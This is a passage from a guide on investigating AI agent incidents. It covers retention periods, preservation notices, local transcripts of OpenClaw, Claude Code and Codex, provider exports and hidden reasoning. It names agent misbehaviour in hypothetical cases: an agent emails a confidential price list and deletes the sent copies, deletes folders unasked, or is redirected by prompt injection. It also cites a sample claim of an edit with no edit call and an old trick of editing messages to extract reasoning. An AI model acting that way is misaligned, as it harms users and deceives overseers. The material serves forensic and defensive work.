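| Anthropic | Inputs and outputs, Fable and Mythos models | At least 30 days | Longer for safety investigations or legal duties |
| Anthropic | Claude Managed Agents sessions | Until the customer deletes them | Zero data retention does not apply |
| Anthropic | Claude Enterprise activity log and local session transcripts | 6 years | A shorter custom period also applies to the transcripts |
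| Google | Gemini app activity | 18 months by default | 72 hours if the user has turned activity saving off |
| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts to Google's models (2025) | Up to 30 days | Some customers exempt |
| Microsoft | Entra sign-in and audit logs | 7 days free, 30 days paid | Customers can send them to their own storage |
| User's computer | Claude Code transcripts | 30 days after the last change | Deletion happens at the next start |
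| User's computer | OpenClaw runtime logs | 24 hours | Deletion happens at the next start or change of logging settings |
| User's computer | OpenClaw's list of subagent runs | 60 minutes after each entry's creation, by default | Some settings remove entries as soon as the subagent finishes |
| Mail service | Deleted email | Often about 30 days | The user can empty the trash sooner |

A subagent's transcript often stays on the disk after OpenClaw removes the subagent from its list, so the shortest period in the table is less harmful than it seems.

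### Zero data retention

Some business customers have a zero data retention contract, under which the provider does not store their inputs and outputs after answering. These customers still have several reasons to ask whether the provider holds any records of the incident.

Some features cannot work without storage. Anthropic keeps batch jobs for 29 days and code execution data for up to 30 days, and customers with zero data retention can still use both features. A developer can therefore create a provider-held record without realising it. Anthropic may also keep flagged content for up to two years regardless of the contract. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models, after written notice, if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It may then keep and review content that its classifiers flag.

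The agent may also have used the wrong account. Anthropic applies zero retention only to requests made through a login belonging to the organisation that has the contract. If a developer used Claude Code with a personal login, zero retention doesn't cover that session.

OpenAI and Anthropic are now moving some of these records to the customer. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an OpenAI system that monitors for misuse while the data stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or with OpenAI under the customer's encryption keys. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Anthropic is introducing a similar system, which stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud account. Until it is ready, some customers can use the Fable models with zero retention. Under these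 arrangements, an investigator will have to ask the operator for records that the provider would once have held, and an operator who wants to hide what happened may be able to delete them.

### One incident, found on three dates

Suppose a developer at a small company runs Claude Code on a laptop, using Claude Fable 5.1 through the company's ordinary API account. The company uses the free tier of Entra. On day 0 the developer asks the agent to tidy a shared mailbox, and the agent emails a confidential price list to customers, then deletes the sent copies. The developer closes the session that evening and starts new ones every working day after that.

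| Record | Found on day 3 | Found on day 25 | Found on day 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript on the laptop | Intact | Intact for about 5 more days | Gone |
| Anthropic's copy of inputs and outputs | Held | Held for at least 5 more days | Probably gone, unless flagged or under a legal hold |
| Entra sign-in logs | Held for 4 more days | Gone | Gone |
| Deleted messages in the mailbox | In the trash | In the trash for about 5 more days | Gone |
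| Emails the customers received | Held by the customers | Held, if not deleted | Held, if not deleted |

On day 3 the company can still collect everything except the live session, and the sign-in logs are the most urgent. By day 25 it has lost those logs, which might have distinguished the agent's sign-ins from the developer's, but the transcript still records the calls that sent the emails. By day 40 the customers' copies show what arrived and when, but they are poor evidence of whether a person or an agent sent it.

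Small changes in the setup alter the result. If the laptop had been switched off since day 20, the transcript would still be on its disk on day 40, but starting Claude Code would delete it. Under zero data retention, Anthropic would normally have no copy on any of the three dates, so the only full record of the session would be on the laptop. If the developer had signed in through a Claude Enterprise plan with the Compliance API already on, Anthropic would by default still hold a transcript on day 40. If the agent had been OpenClaw, its transcript would probably have survived on the disk, but its list of subagents would have been empty within about an hour. Any restart after the first day would also have removed its runtime logs.

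### What a preservation notice can compel

A preservation notice asks a company to suspend the deletion of particular records, not to hand them over, so the sender can write it before deciding what else to request. AI Investigations recommends sending one to the provider on the first day, naming the account and the time window. Adding the model, any session or request identifiers from the transcript and the kinds of record wanted should make the data easier to find. The notice should go to the company that ran the model, which for Amazon Bedrock is AWS. The owners of affected systems, such as a mail host or a bank, need their own notices.

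A letter from a private person generally cannot force an uninvolved company to keep records. Beyond any minimum storage time set by law, how long the company keeps them depends on its own policy, which may allow longer storage in some cases. OpenAI's policy lets it keep API logs longer if reasonably necessary to protect a third party from harm. Anthropic's consumer policy lets it keep chats "to resolve disputes", but its list of exceptions for business customers does not mention disputes. The letter can quote the relevant exception, but the company may still refuse.

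The same letter carries more weight if the recipient may end up in court. In US federal courts, a party that expects litigation must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it fails to do so and the lost records cannot be replaced, a judge can impose penalties. The letter makes it hard for an operator or provider to claim later that it did not expect litigation.

Under the US Stored Communications Act, police and other government bodies can require communication and remote computing services to preserve existing records for 90 days, and a second request extends this by another 90. A model provider might dispute that it is such a service. In the EU, people who need their personal data for a legal claim can use the GDPR to ask a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. For API traffic, Anthropic describes itself as a processor acting for its customer,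 the operator, so that request would normally go to the operator. A court order can override a provider's usual deletion, as one did for OpenAI in the New York Times case.

US authorities have also begun to press companies to preserve records. Robinson reports that in December 2026 the FBI told organisations to preserve sign-in and audit records after AI-driven intrusions. In the same week, the Justice Department told prosecutors in a memorandum to consider whether a company could preserve evidence about its AI systems when an investigation began. The memorandum creates no new legal duty, but it gives operators a reason to suspend automatic deletion as soon as they learn of an incident.

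No notice or order can recover a record that has expired or that was never stored because of zero data retention. A notice that arrives on day 29 may leave the provider only one day to find the account and act. A notice also alerts its recipient, so if the operator is under suspicion and can delete a hosted session, it is safer to approach the provider or a court first.

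## Reading the records on the user's side

An investigator who has copied an agent's files still has to work out what each file records. Gruber and Hilgert did this for the personal assistant OpenClaw, in what they describe as the first forensic study of such a program.

### How Gruber and Hilgert found the traces

They began with OpenClaw's source code, which showed where the program could save data. They then used differential analysis, in which a researcher copies a disk, performs one action, copies the disk again and compares the copies. The method resembles the Münster researchers' tests with known actions, except that it covers the whole disk.

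The researchers started with a virtual machine running Debian Linux without OpenClaw. They installed the agent, set it up, sent it text and voice messages, added calendar events and had it start subagents, saving an image of the disk after each step. A script compared each image with the one before and listed every file that had appeared, disappeared or changed its name, contents or timestamps. The researchers filtered out unrelated background changes, then opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had done.

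The result is a catalogue of files and their meanings, which an investigator can use on a seized computer without repeating the experiments. It covers only the core functions of one version of OpenClaw on one operating system, and the program was changing quickly during the study, so investigators should check that the version from the incident uses the same files.

### What OpenClaw saves

The session transcript is the richest source. It is a text file in which each line is an entry with its own identifier and that of its parent, the entry it follows. When the model requests a tool, OpenClaw saves the tool's name, the arguments and a call identifier. A later entry repeats the call identifier and adds the output, a timestamp and a field that marks errors. For a shell command, it may also give the duration and the exit code, a number that normally indicates success or failure. An investigator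 can therefore use the call identifier to match a request to its result without guessing from the times.

The same file contains the user's messages. Each Telegram message begins with the time and the sender's name, handle and numeric ID, so an investigator can compare it with Telegram's own copy. The user may have seen much less than the transcript contains. With Google's Gemini models, for example, OpenClaw forwards only the text that the model marks as final and hides the reasoning and tool calls. A deletion recorded in the transcript is therefore not evidence that the user knew about it.

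OpenClaw's settings file lists the model, the permissions and the channels people can use to reach the agent. OpenClaw also keeps backups of earlier versions, each with the time of its last change. Suppose an agent caused harm on 10 March, the backups date from 2 and 8 March, and the current file dates from 15 March. The 8 March backup then best approximates the settings at the time of the incident. Comparing it with the current file might show that somebody removed a permission afterward.

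The agent's memory consists mostly of ordinary text files. `USER.md` contains facts about the user, such as current projects and preferences. `MEMORY.md` contains long-term notes that OpenClaw adds to the model's instructions, and a daily file contains notes the agent makes when the user asks it to remember something. Any of these files may have changed since the incident. An investigator can recover some earlier versions from the transcript, which contains the text the agent read from these files or wrote to them, but not changes the user made in a text editor.

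Unattended work leaves separate records. `cron/jobs.json` lists scheduled tasks with their timing and instructions, and each task has a run history with times and outcomes. `HEARTBEAT.md` lists other tasks that the agent carries out periodically. When the agent starts a subagent, the agent's own transcript records the instructions it gave, a summary of the result and the identifier of the subagent's session, which an investigator can use to find the subagent's transcript.

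### Five classes of evidence

Gruber and Hilgert sort these files into five classes. They then apply the same classes to two earlier studies, one by Dragonas and colleagues (2024) on ChatGPT's mobile app and one by Walker and colleagues (2024) on AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for building multi-agent systems.

| Class | Example from OpenClaw | AutoGen | ChatGPT mobile app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Reasoning text in the transcript | None recovered from the disk | None |
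| Configuration | `openclaw.json`, the settings file | Agent definitions and system prompt in Python scripts | Account details, app preferences, custom instructions |
| Memory | `MEMORY.md` | Nothing on the disk | Saved conversations, but no agent memory |
| Communication | Telegram messages in the transcript | Encrypted network traffic | Messages, voice recordings, uploaded files |
| Actions | Tool calls and their results | None recovered | Almost none |

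AutoGen runs agents, but its reasoning and action classes are almost as empty as those for the ChatGPT app, which was not an agent. AutoGen's developers had deprecated its runtime logging, and Walker and colleagues did not look for reasoning or for structured records of actions, so the gap may partly reflect how they searched. That is the best argument for using the five classes as a checklist, since an investigator who has to fill in every row is less likely to overlook a class.

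Everything in the two earlier studies fitted into the five classes, but this is only modest support for the classes because they are broad. *FALC* (2026), a later catalogue of AI evidence that builds on the OpenClaw study, also lists marks that some AI systems leave in the content they generate, such as watermarks or generation settings in a file's metadata. Such a mark could link a file to an AI system after the transcript is gone.

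The classes also help distinguish what an agent could do from what it did. A settings file that lists an email tool shows that the agent could have sent an email, but only a tool call, a log entry or a record at the mail service is evidence that it did.

### Claude Code and Codex

The two coding agents discussed earlier save many of the same types of record in hidden folders in the user's home directory.

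| Record | Claude Code, in `~/.claude` | Codex, in `~/.codex` |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcripts | `projects/`, in a folder named after the working directory | `sessions/`, in folders by year, month and day |
| History across sessions | `history.jsonl` | `history.jsonl`, if the setting is on |
| Main settings | `settings.json` | `config.toml` |
| Debug logs | `debug/`, only if someone turned debugging on | `log/codex-tui.log` |

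Investigators can collect these files without the provider's help. Anthropic's *Manage sessions* warns that the format of Claude Code's transcripts is internal and changes between versions, so a script that reads one version's transcripts correctly may misread the next version's. *Lab Notes* (2026), a blog post on using the transcripts as evidence, says they have no tamper detection.

The most detailed account of the format is Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Adapter*, the documentation for an open-source tool that reassembles sessions from the files. The tool's developers checked their interpretation of the format against one machine's history of about 3,000 files and 1.1 GB. The numbers may not be typical, and Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) describes the tool as pre-alpha. But the measurements reveal several mistakes that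 an investigator could easily make.

A reader can easily miss most of the subagents. A listing of the main subagent folder found 107 transcripts, while a full search found 2,910, because most were in deeper folders for automated workflows. A reader can also miss some of what the user said. About a third of the messages people typed were in a separate type of entry, which Claude Code uses for text entered while the agent is working. Someone who read only the ordinary messages could overlook the user's order to stop.

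The labels "user" and "assistant" are also unreliable. Claude Code inserts some of its own text under the user role. It also writes some assistant messages itself, and marks them as synthetic. An investigator who ignored the mark could attribute Claude Code's words to the model.

The transcripts also contain duplicate entries, which Claude Code writes just before it summarises a long conversation. The later copy is less reliable, because in 314 of 1,533 pairs it had lost the command output that the first copy contained. Even after the developers had removed the duplicates, nearly 3% of entries with timestamps were out of order, so within a single file, line order is a better guide to the sequence of events than the timestamps.

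The pairing of calls and results was very reliable. In one count, each of 103,503 tool calls had exactly one result after duplicates were removed. A later count found seven calls without a result, all made by subagents and each on the last line of its file. An investigator can't tell from the transcript whether those seven commands ran. A result with no error mark doesn't prove that the call succeeded, because Claude Code often omits the error field.

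Some useful evidence lies outside the transcripts. Anthropic documents a `file-history` folder with copies of files from before Claude edited them, which can show what an edit changed. Large tool outputs have their own folder. The prompt history contains what the user typed, with the time and project, and automatic deletion does not remove it. On the machine that Apache SkyWalking measured, the history listed 345 sessions, of which 330 no longer had a transcript. An investigator could see what the user had asked for in those 330 sessions but would need other records to find out what the agent did.

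Subagents' transcripts can also outlast the main one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code deletes them together, but 12 of 41 session folders on the same machine contained subagent records and no main transcript. Less often, an investigator may find a memory dump created by Claude Code's `/heapdump` command. This file contains the full conversation, and Anthropic says that neither automatic deletion nor the command for clearing a project's data removes it.

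A transcript may be missing even though a session took place, because users can move the whole folder or stop Claude Code from writing transcripts. One action can also appear in two transcripts. When a user branches a session, Claude Code copies the conversation so far into a new file, so an investigator who reads both files could count the same deletion twice. If someone resumes the same session in two terminals, Claude Code mixes both conversations in one file. Anthropic also offers a command that asks an old session a question. Investigators should not use it on the original transcript, because Claude Code adds the new exchange to that file.

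Public descriptions of Codex's files are less detailed. *Codex (OpenAI) Session Files Structure* (2025) describes the folder structure, and *Codex CLI Session Analytics* (2026) reports that since September 2025 Codex has saved every turn, tool call and approval decision in a transcript. The approval decisions can show whether anyone had a chance to prevent an action.

A search for Codex transcripts by their usual file ending, `.jsonl`, will miss some of them. *Codex CLI Session Lifecycle* (2026) explains that Codex compresses older transcripts into files ending in `.zst`. Archived sessions move to another folder, `archived_sessions`, as Aident's *Codex Session JSONL Filling Your Disk?* (2026) found in a test of one July 2026 version. Codex also keeps an index of sessions in a small database, which does not update immediately when someone deletes a transcript by hand. An index entry without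 a file may therefore be a sign that somebody removed evidence.

None of this applies to tasks the user sent to Codex's cloud mode. OpenAI runs those in its own environment, so the commands leave no traces on the user's computer.

### Browser agents

Much less is known about the local traces of browser agents. Unlike Operator, an assistant inside the user's own browser, such as Copilot in Edge or Gemini in Chrome, may leave conversation fragments in the browser's profile folder, which also holds the browsing history, cookies and data stored by websites. Investigators should copy the whole folder, since the history alone may not show whether the user or the assistant opened a page.

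The websites an agent visited may help settle that. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven browsing agents and a group of people book flights, shop and post in a forum on a website built for the study. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The browser's technical details were less useful because several agents could share them. The researchers' method detected all seven agents, while the bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web security company, detected one.

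This evidence exists only if the site recorded such behaviour during the visit. Wang and colleagues had set up their site to record it, but an ordinary shop may have saved only the pages requested and the order placed. The method is therefore more promising for sites that prepare in advance than for an investigator who arrives afterwards.

### Tracing one action to its origin

Once an investigator has found a harmful action in a transcript, Gruber and Hilgert recommend working backwards to establish what led to it. Suppose OpenClaw deleted a folder of customer files at 03:10. The investigator finds the tool call and its result, then follows the parent identifiers back to the entry that started that stretch of work.

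If the entry is a message from a person, its header or the session index may identify the account that sent it. The wording of the request may fully explain the deletion, as "Delete the 2023 customer folder" does, or leave the choice of folder to the agent, as "free up some space" does.

If no message came just before the action, the history of scheduled tasks may show a run at 03:10. That would explain the timing, but not who or what created the task. The investigator should look for the tool call that added the task and trace that call back too, possibly to a user's request from weeks earlier. If there is no such call, a person may have edited the task list directly.

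The agent's memory might include a note that it can remove old customer files. The investigator needs evidence that this note reached the model, such as a tool call that read the memory file during the session. Then they look for the call that wrote the note. If the agent wrote it after reading an email from a stranger, the deletion may have resulted from a prompt injection, even if nobody sent the agent anything on the night of the deletion.

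The agent may have taken a step the user didn't ask for. For example, the user might have asked for a backup, and the agent might have deleted a folder to make room because the disk was full. The transcript would then show the request, a failed command and the deletion, in that order. Any reasoning text between them may suggest why the agent chose that folder.

If a subagent carried out the deletion, the investigator has to find the call that started the subagent and continue in the parent's transcript.

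The same approach works in Claude Code, with different fields. Investigators can follow parent links from a model's entry to the prompt it answers, which the entry itself does not name. In a sample of 400 such entries, Apache SkyWalking reached the prompt every time, in at most seven steps. A field on the prompt usually shows whether a person typed it or it was an automatic notification, such as one that a background task has finished. The field does not identify the person, so if several people use the machine, investigators need other evidence of who typed the prompt.

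Prompts sent by another program have a different mark, but it is not conclusive. Of 36 entries with this mark, 35 contained a program's prompt and one contained a message from a person who had resumed the session. The parent links break where Claude Code has summarised a long conversation. A separate field leads back to the last message before the summary, and an investigator who overlooks it may never reach the original request.

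A person who did not ask for an action may still have approved it. In Codex, an approval can come from the user, a rule in the settings or an automatic reviewer. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes an optional telemetry feed that records whether the user or the settings made each decision. The feed is off by default. Without it, an investigator should compare the approval with the settings in force before concluding that a person agreed.

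### What the disk does not hold

The most important missing record is the exact input the model received before it acted. OpenClaw sometimes saves a report that lists the files it added to the prompt and their lengths. Gruber and Hilgert found that this report may disappear or describe only the latest state. OpenClaw's runtime logs can list the tools the model had available, but without identifying the session, so an investigator has to match the logs to sessions by time.

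Newer versions of Claude Code save more of the model's input. In transcripts from version 2.1.259 onwards, Apache SkyWalking found snapshots of the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of that input. About half of the 736 snapshots in one history also contained the tool descriptions. The snapshots came from sessions in the extension for the VS Code editor, so the command-line version may differ.

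Even these snapshots contain only part of the input. Anthropic's documentation lists "a record of a request" to the model as one thing a transcript line can contain, which probably refers to these snapshots. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary* states that Claude Code never writes the complete request to disk. An investigator can reconstruct the likely input from the snapshot, the messages and the tool results, but the reconstruction leaves out anything the provider added.

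This matters most when the dispute is about what was in the model's context. Suppose an agent read a web page with hidden instructions at 10:00 and leaked a file at 14:00. The transcript can show that the harness received the page. If Claude Code summarised the conversation at noon, an investigator can check whether the summary included the hidden instructions. If it didn't, the page is a weaker explanation for the leak, unless the agent had already acted on the instructions or saved them to memory.

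Much of the reasoning is also missing. Claude Code's transcripts on the measured machine contained more than 60,000 reasoning entries, but most had no readable text. The readable text totaled about 0.1 MB, compared with 146 MB of signatures that only the provider can use. OpenClaw's transcripts can be more informative, and Gruber and Hilgert found the summaries from Gemini 2.5 Flash detailed and useful.

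Smaller gaps affect the timing. For most tools, Claude Code does not record how long a command ran, and the interval between a call and its result also includes time spent waiting. If Claude Code retried a failed request to the provider, the transcript does not link the two attempts. Apache SkyWalking labels such information as unavailable instead of estimating it, and an investigator's report should do the same.

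## What the provider records and what it shows to customers

A provider may hold the exact input the model received and the model's full reasoning, which are usually missing from the user's disk. Customers can see only part of what the provider holds, and how much depends on the product and the plan.

### What the backend can hold

Providers publish little about their internal logs. Investigators can learn some of what the logs contain from the exports providers offer, and infer more from how the services work.

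| Record | Documented | Only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Model's input | Anthropic captures Claude Enterprise sessions as requests reach its servers | Anthropic keeps the system prompt and tool definitions, which its export omits |
| Full reasoning | Anthropic's servers can decrypt the encrypted copy they send to customers | A log contains the reasoning in readable form |
| Model version | Anthropic's and OpenAI's exports name the model | Internal logs identify the exact build behind the name |
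| Safety flags | Anthropic keeps classifier scores | Staff can match a score to a particular tool call |
| Account and network details | Both companies' exports include account identifiers and IP addresses | Internal logs contain further connection details |
| Hosted tools | Anthropic logs each tool call and result in Managed Agents | Lower-level logs of the sandbox exist |

According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, when an employee of a Claude Enterprise customer uses Claude Code, Anthropic assembles a transcript from the requests that reach its servers and collects nothing else from the computer. Later edits to the transcript on the employee's laptop don't change Anthropic's copy of the earlier requests. The export has a marker in place of the system prompt. Anthropic evidently received that prompt, but the marker doesn't show that it kept the text.

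The export names the model for each reply. This is more useful than a single name in a settings file because, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*, an application may switch models during a conversation, for example after a safety classifier refuses a request. Customers can also learn something about the provider's safety systems from a refusal. On several recent Claude models, a refused request may come back with a category such as `reasoning_extraction`, which means somebody tried to make the model print its hidden reasoning.

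### A request for an action is not the action

A provider does not observe actions that the customer's harness carries out, as in the README example. Anthropic warns that its transcripts of sessions on users' machines do not show "what occurred on the device".

Suppose the model sends the harness a request to run `cleanup.sh`, a script that deletes 4,000 files and prints "done". The provider's record contains the script's name and the word "done". It contains the script's code only if the agent read or wrote it during the session. If the laptop loses power before the harness returns the result, the record ends with the request, exactly as it would if the user had closed the program before the script ran.

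The timestamps have a similar limit. In a sample transcript that Anthropic publishes, a user asks Claude to fix a failing test. The request, Claude's reply and its call to read the test file are all stamped 14:02:11, while the file's contents and Claude's next message are both stamped 14:02:38. The times appear to belong to the captured requests rather than to individual events, so the computer could have read the file at any point in those 27 seconds. In its last message, Claude says it has updated the test, but the sample contains no call that edits a file. In a real transcript, that message would not be evidence that the edit was made.

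A provider that runs the tools on its own servers can have much better evidence, but it may not share all of it with customers. For web searches and code execution, Anthropic's export includes the search query or code the model submitted, but replaces the search results and code output with a note that content was omitted.

### What customers can export

| Export | Format and identifiers | Main contents | Main gaps |
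|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Enterprise session transcripts | JSON; session, message, user and tool-call IDs | Prompts, replies, tool calls, text results, model names | Reasoning, system prompt, tool definitions, images |
| Anthropic's Activity Feed | JSON; activity and account IDs | Sign-ins, chat and file events, administrative changes, IP addresses | Text of prompts and replies |
| OpenAI's Codex log | JSON Lines; session, turn and call IDs | Prompts, replies, tool inputs, approvals, model, token counts | Applications built on OpenAI's API |
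| OpenAI's workspace agents log | JSON Lines; agent, run and message IDs | What started each run, system prompt, memory access, connector calls | Applications built on OpenAI's API |
| Responses stored by OpenAI's API | JSON; response and item IDs | Output, token counts, reasoning summary if requested | Full reasoning |
| Amazon Bedrock invocation log | One record per call, with the caller's identity | Full request and response | Off by default; misses one entry point |

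JSON is a text format that labels each value, and JSON Lines puts one such record on each line.

Individual users don't get these business exports. They can download their own account data from ChatGPT and Claude, but the download may not include tool calls or the name of the model. An investigator can use the test with known actions to check whether it does.

### Using Anthropic's exports

Anthropic's export of session transcripts limits each tool input and each text entry in a result to 10,000 bytes by default, but the customer can request up to about 1 MiB. Investigators should request the larger size, because the harmful command in a long script may come after the first 10,000 bytes. The export also leaves out the working folder and the type of terminal, which a company can collect through a separate telemetry feed if it set one up before the incident.

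As in Claude Code's own transcripts, text under the user's role may not come from the user. Project instructions, such as those in a `CLAUDE.md` file, appear as ordinary user messages. So do some skills, which are packaged instructions for particular tasks. An investigator could mistake an instruction a colleague wrote months earlier for one the user gave on the day of the incident.

A session's listed start time can also be later than its actual start. Anthropic applies the retention period to each captured request separately, so the listed start moves later as the oldest requests expire. If a session was already running when the company turned on the export, its listed start is the time of the first request Anthropic captured.

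A reply of "not found" is weak evidence that a session never took place. Anthropic gives the same reply whether the session does not exist, the key lacks access to it, zero data retention applied or every request has expired. The export also excludes Claude Code sessions that used a developer's API key, ran through a cloud reseller or ran in Anthropic's cloud. If an employee used Claude Code on one laptop with both a company login and a personal API key, the export could therefore contain only some of those sessions.

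If a company that manages its own encryption keys disables its key, Anthropic's system returns an error instead of the transcript, although the list of sessions remains available. An operator under investigation could use this to block access to transcripts. Deletion by users is less of a problem in Claude's add-ins for Microsoft 365 and Google's office apps, because it removes the conversation only from the app. Anthropic's copy stays in the export until it expires.

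Transcripts of sessions that run in Anthropic's cloud with Cowork, its agent for office work, also omit some of the text the model received. According to Anthropic's *遠端* ("Remote"), Claude's apps add notes for the model to some user messages without showing them to the user. The export returns some of these notes as blank text with a label, so an investigator can tell that the model received an extra instruction but not what it was.

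The Activity Feed covers events around the sessions, and Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* lists several ways to misread it. A "chat viewed" event means that an app loaded the chat, possibly in the background, so it doesn't show that a person looked at it. Some processes that Anthropic runs on a user's behalf appear under that user's name. The feed contains no deletion event when a chat expires under the company's retention policy, so a chat without one may no longer exist. The feed no longer includes file names, even for older events. An investigator has to look up each name from the file's identifier, which is impossible once the file is deleted.

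Anthropic lists an activity type for access to customer data by its own employees. Records of this type can help document who handled the evidence before the investigator received it.

### Using OpenAI's exports

OpenAI offers its Compliance Platform only to Enterprise and Edu customers, who have to log in to read the technical documentation, but Elastic, which makes log-search software, publishes a detailed list of the fields its product receives. OpenAI delivers the logs as files that each cover a period of time and describes them as immutable. That should protect events from later editing, but the files expire within about 30 days.

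Like Codex's local transcripts, the Codex log includes decisions to approve or deny tool calls. It also records which program sent the request, such as the command-line or web version of Codex, so an investigator can tell whether to look for records on a laptop.

The log for workspace agents, which companies build inside ChatGPT, has more information about an agent's instructions than Anthropic's transcripts do, because it includes a field for a copy of the agent's system prompt. Other fields show whether a user's message, a schedule or another service started the run. If an agent deletes a customer's record at night, an investigator can check for a schedule identifier instead of guessing from the time whether the run was scheduled. The log also has the path of each memory file the agent accessed.

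OpenAI's sign-in log includes the IP address, an approximate location and a TLS fingerprint, which is a short code derived from how a program opens an encrypted connection. The fingerprint can help distinguish a browser from a script, but it can't identify the person at the keyboard. The administrative log also records access to the logs themselves. One of Elastic's sample events shows a program using an API key to request a list of log files, and includes the program's IP address. Investigators can use such events to find out who else was downloading the logs.

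The logs a customer receives depend on the type of account. Cribl, another company that processes logs, notes that requests for a whole organisation return only two types of log, both about connected apps. The Codex log and the conversation messages are available only through requests for a single workspace, so an investigator who searches the whole organisation may conclude that these records don't exist.

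### Developers and cloud customers

Companies that build an agent on a provider's API often see the least of what the provider records. Anthropic's *Compliance API* explains that a developer organisation outside a Claude Enterprise account can query only the Activity Feed. Anthropic's *Audit della Piattaforma Claude per la conformità API* says that, for these customers, the Compliance API does not log interactions with the model. The feed can show that someone created an API key, but not what an agent did with it.

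OpenAI has a similar gap. Enkrypt AI, a security company, warns that applications built on OpenAI's API do not appear in ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs. Developers can fetch a stored API response if they know its identifier, so any response identifiers in the application's own logs are worth preserving.

Bedrock's invocation log can match the model's input more closely than Anthropic's own export, because it records the full request, including the system prompt and tool definitions that the application sent. But the log probably doesn't contain Claude's full reasoning in readable form, because recent Claude models don't return it to customers.

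### How providers hide reasoning

Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text of its reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. On many recent models, Anthropic now omits the summary too unless the developer asks for it. This default probably explains why the Claude Code transcripts that Apache SkyWalking measured contained so little readable reasoning.

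Other providers have similar policies. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, written when GPT-5.5 was current, states that the company does not expose the raw reasoning and provides summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* says that reasoning steps always contain an encrypted signature and sometimes a summary.

The encryption lets an agent continue its reasoning without revealing it to the customer. The provider's server encrypts the full reasoning and attaches it to the model's reply. The harness sends the encrypted block back with the next request, and the server decrypts it so the model can continue from it. The user's disk may therefore hold a complete encrypted copy of the reasoning, which only the provider can read.

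Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* gives two reasons for this secrecy. The main one is to prevent distillation, in which another developer trains a model on Claude's output to copy its abilities. Anthropic says customers could previously edit the messages before an encrypted block and get Claude to print the reasoning inside. On some models, the server now returns an error if anyone has changed the earlier messages, tools or system prompt. The second is privacy, since reasoning can contain private information that a leaked transcript would make public. On several models, a block can be used only by the account that created it or a linked account.

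Both reasons justify withholding the reasoning from the public, but neither rules out controlled disclosure to an investigator. Ezell and colleagues give a model's chain of thought as an example of useful but sensitive information that is missing from incident reports based on public data. They recommend that developers keep information about incidents and give it to investigators on request.

Without the full text of the model's reasoning, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the model noticed a warning or considered a safer action. A summary helps, but at Anthropic a different model writes it, so an omission could be the second model's mistake. Some Claude models also write progress updates for the person watching the agent. When a developer requests summaries, these updates look the same as the summaries, so an investigator could mistake an update for the model's private reasoning.

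When a provider hides a model's reasoning, customers can still use token counts to tell that the reasoning exists and roughly how long it is. A token is a short piece of text, and providers charge for reasoning tokens even when they hide them. In one of OpenAI's examples, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. A count of zero before a harmful tool call would suggest that there is no hidden reasoning to request for that step.

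The encrypted blocks may be more valuable. If the provider has deleted its logs, a block on the user's disk could be the last copy of the reasoning, and the provider may still be able to decrypt it. No provider documents a procedure for this in an investigation, so success is far from certain. Investigators should still preserve the blocks unchanged, along with the messages around them, and keep the original account open. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* that customers need an enterprise agreement to get Claude's full reasoning, so a large operator should also check whether its contract includes this.

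Some customers do not even have an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. In *Unable to fetch encrypted content with stored responses*, a 2025 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reports getting an error message that encrypted reasoning was unavailable for responses stored on OpenAI's servers. For those responses, the investigator would depend on what OpenAI had kept.

### Reconstructing use from invocation logs

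An invocation log records each call to a model. Gruber and Hilgert credit Chernyshev and colleagues' *Towards Large Language Model (LLM) Forensics Using LLM-based Invocation Log Analysis* (2024) with the first attempt to use such logs to reconstruct what people did with a model and what they intended. The paper studies applications in which a model turns a user's request into a database query. An attacker can word the request so that the model writes a harmful query, such as one that reads another customer's data.

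A database log may show only that the application ran the query. The invocation log can also show the text that led the model to write it. Chernyshev and colleagues therefore argued that developers should turn on this logging before an incident. They also tested 13 language models on analysing the logs and found some potentially useful. The results depended on how much text a model could process at once and on its temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Investigators who use a model this way should therefore record its settings along with its output.

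The team then moved from database queries to agents. Chernyshev's *When AI Investigates AI* describes a 2025 study that tested 12 models on 1,046 simulated attacks. The models had to decide whether an attacker had compromised an agent's task and then reconstruct a timeline. Claude 3.7 Sonnet captured the important details, called "forensic entities", with 86% accuracy. GPT-4o was notably consistent at writing working code to build the timelines.

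An accuracy of 86% is good enough to help an investigator search a large log, but not to replace reading the relevant entries. The researchers also found that requiring a model to be more confident before it reported an attack made its reports more often correct, but caused it to miss many more attacks. Early in an investigation, it makes sense to accept more false alarms, because a person can check and dismiss them, whereas nobody may ever look at an attack the model missed.

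Newer models would probably do better than those in the study, but they still could not recover what the log omits. The simulated attacks also do not show how well the method works on the incomplete exports that customers receive.

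## Requesting the provider's logs

An export contains only what the provider chooses to offer customers. Anyone who wants more, such as a session's safety flags or an API call's log, has to persuade the provider to help or use a legal right that obliges it to, and those rights depend on who is asking.

| Who asks | Route | Addressee | Time limit | Likely yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer | GDPR data-access request | Provider | One month, or three for complex requests | Chats and account details; possibly logs and safety flags |
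| Employee of a business customer | GDPR data-access request | Employer | Same | What the employer can export, without other people's data |
| Business customer | Export tools, contract, support staff | Provider or cloud company | Depends on the contract | Transcripts on some plans; little for API customers |
| Injured outsider | GDPR data-access request; elsewhere a letter or a lawsuit | Operator, if known | One month under the GDPR; none for a letter | Data about the outsider, not the whole session |
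| US civil litigant | Document request or subpoena | Opponent, then provider | Usually 30 days for a written response; often much longer for the data | Relevant logs that still exist, perhaps redacted |
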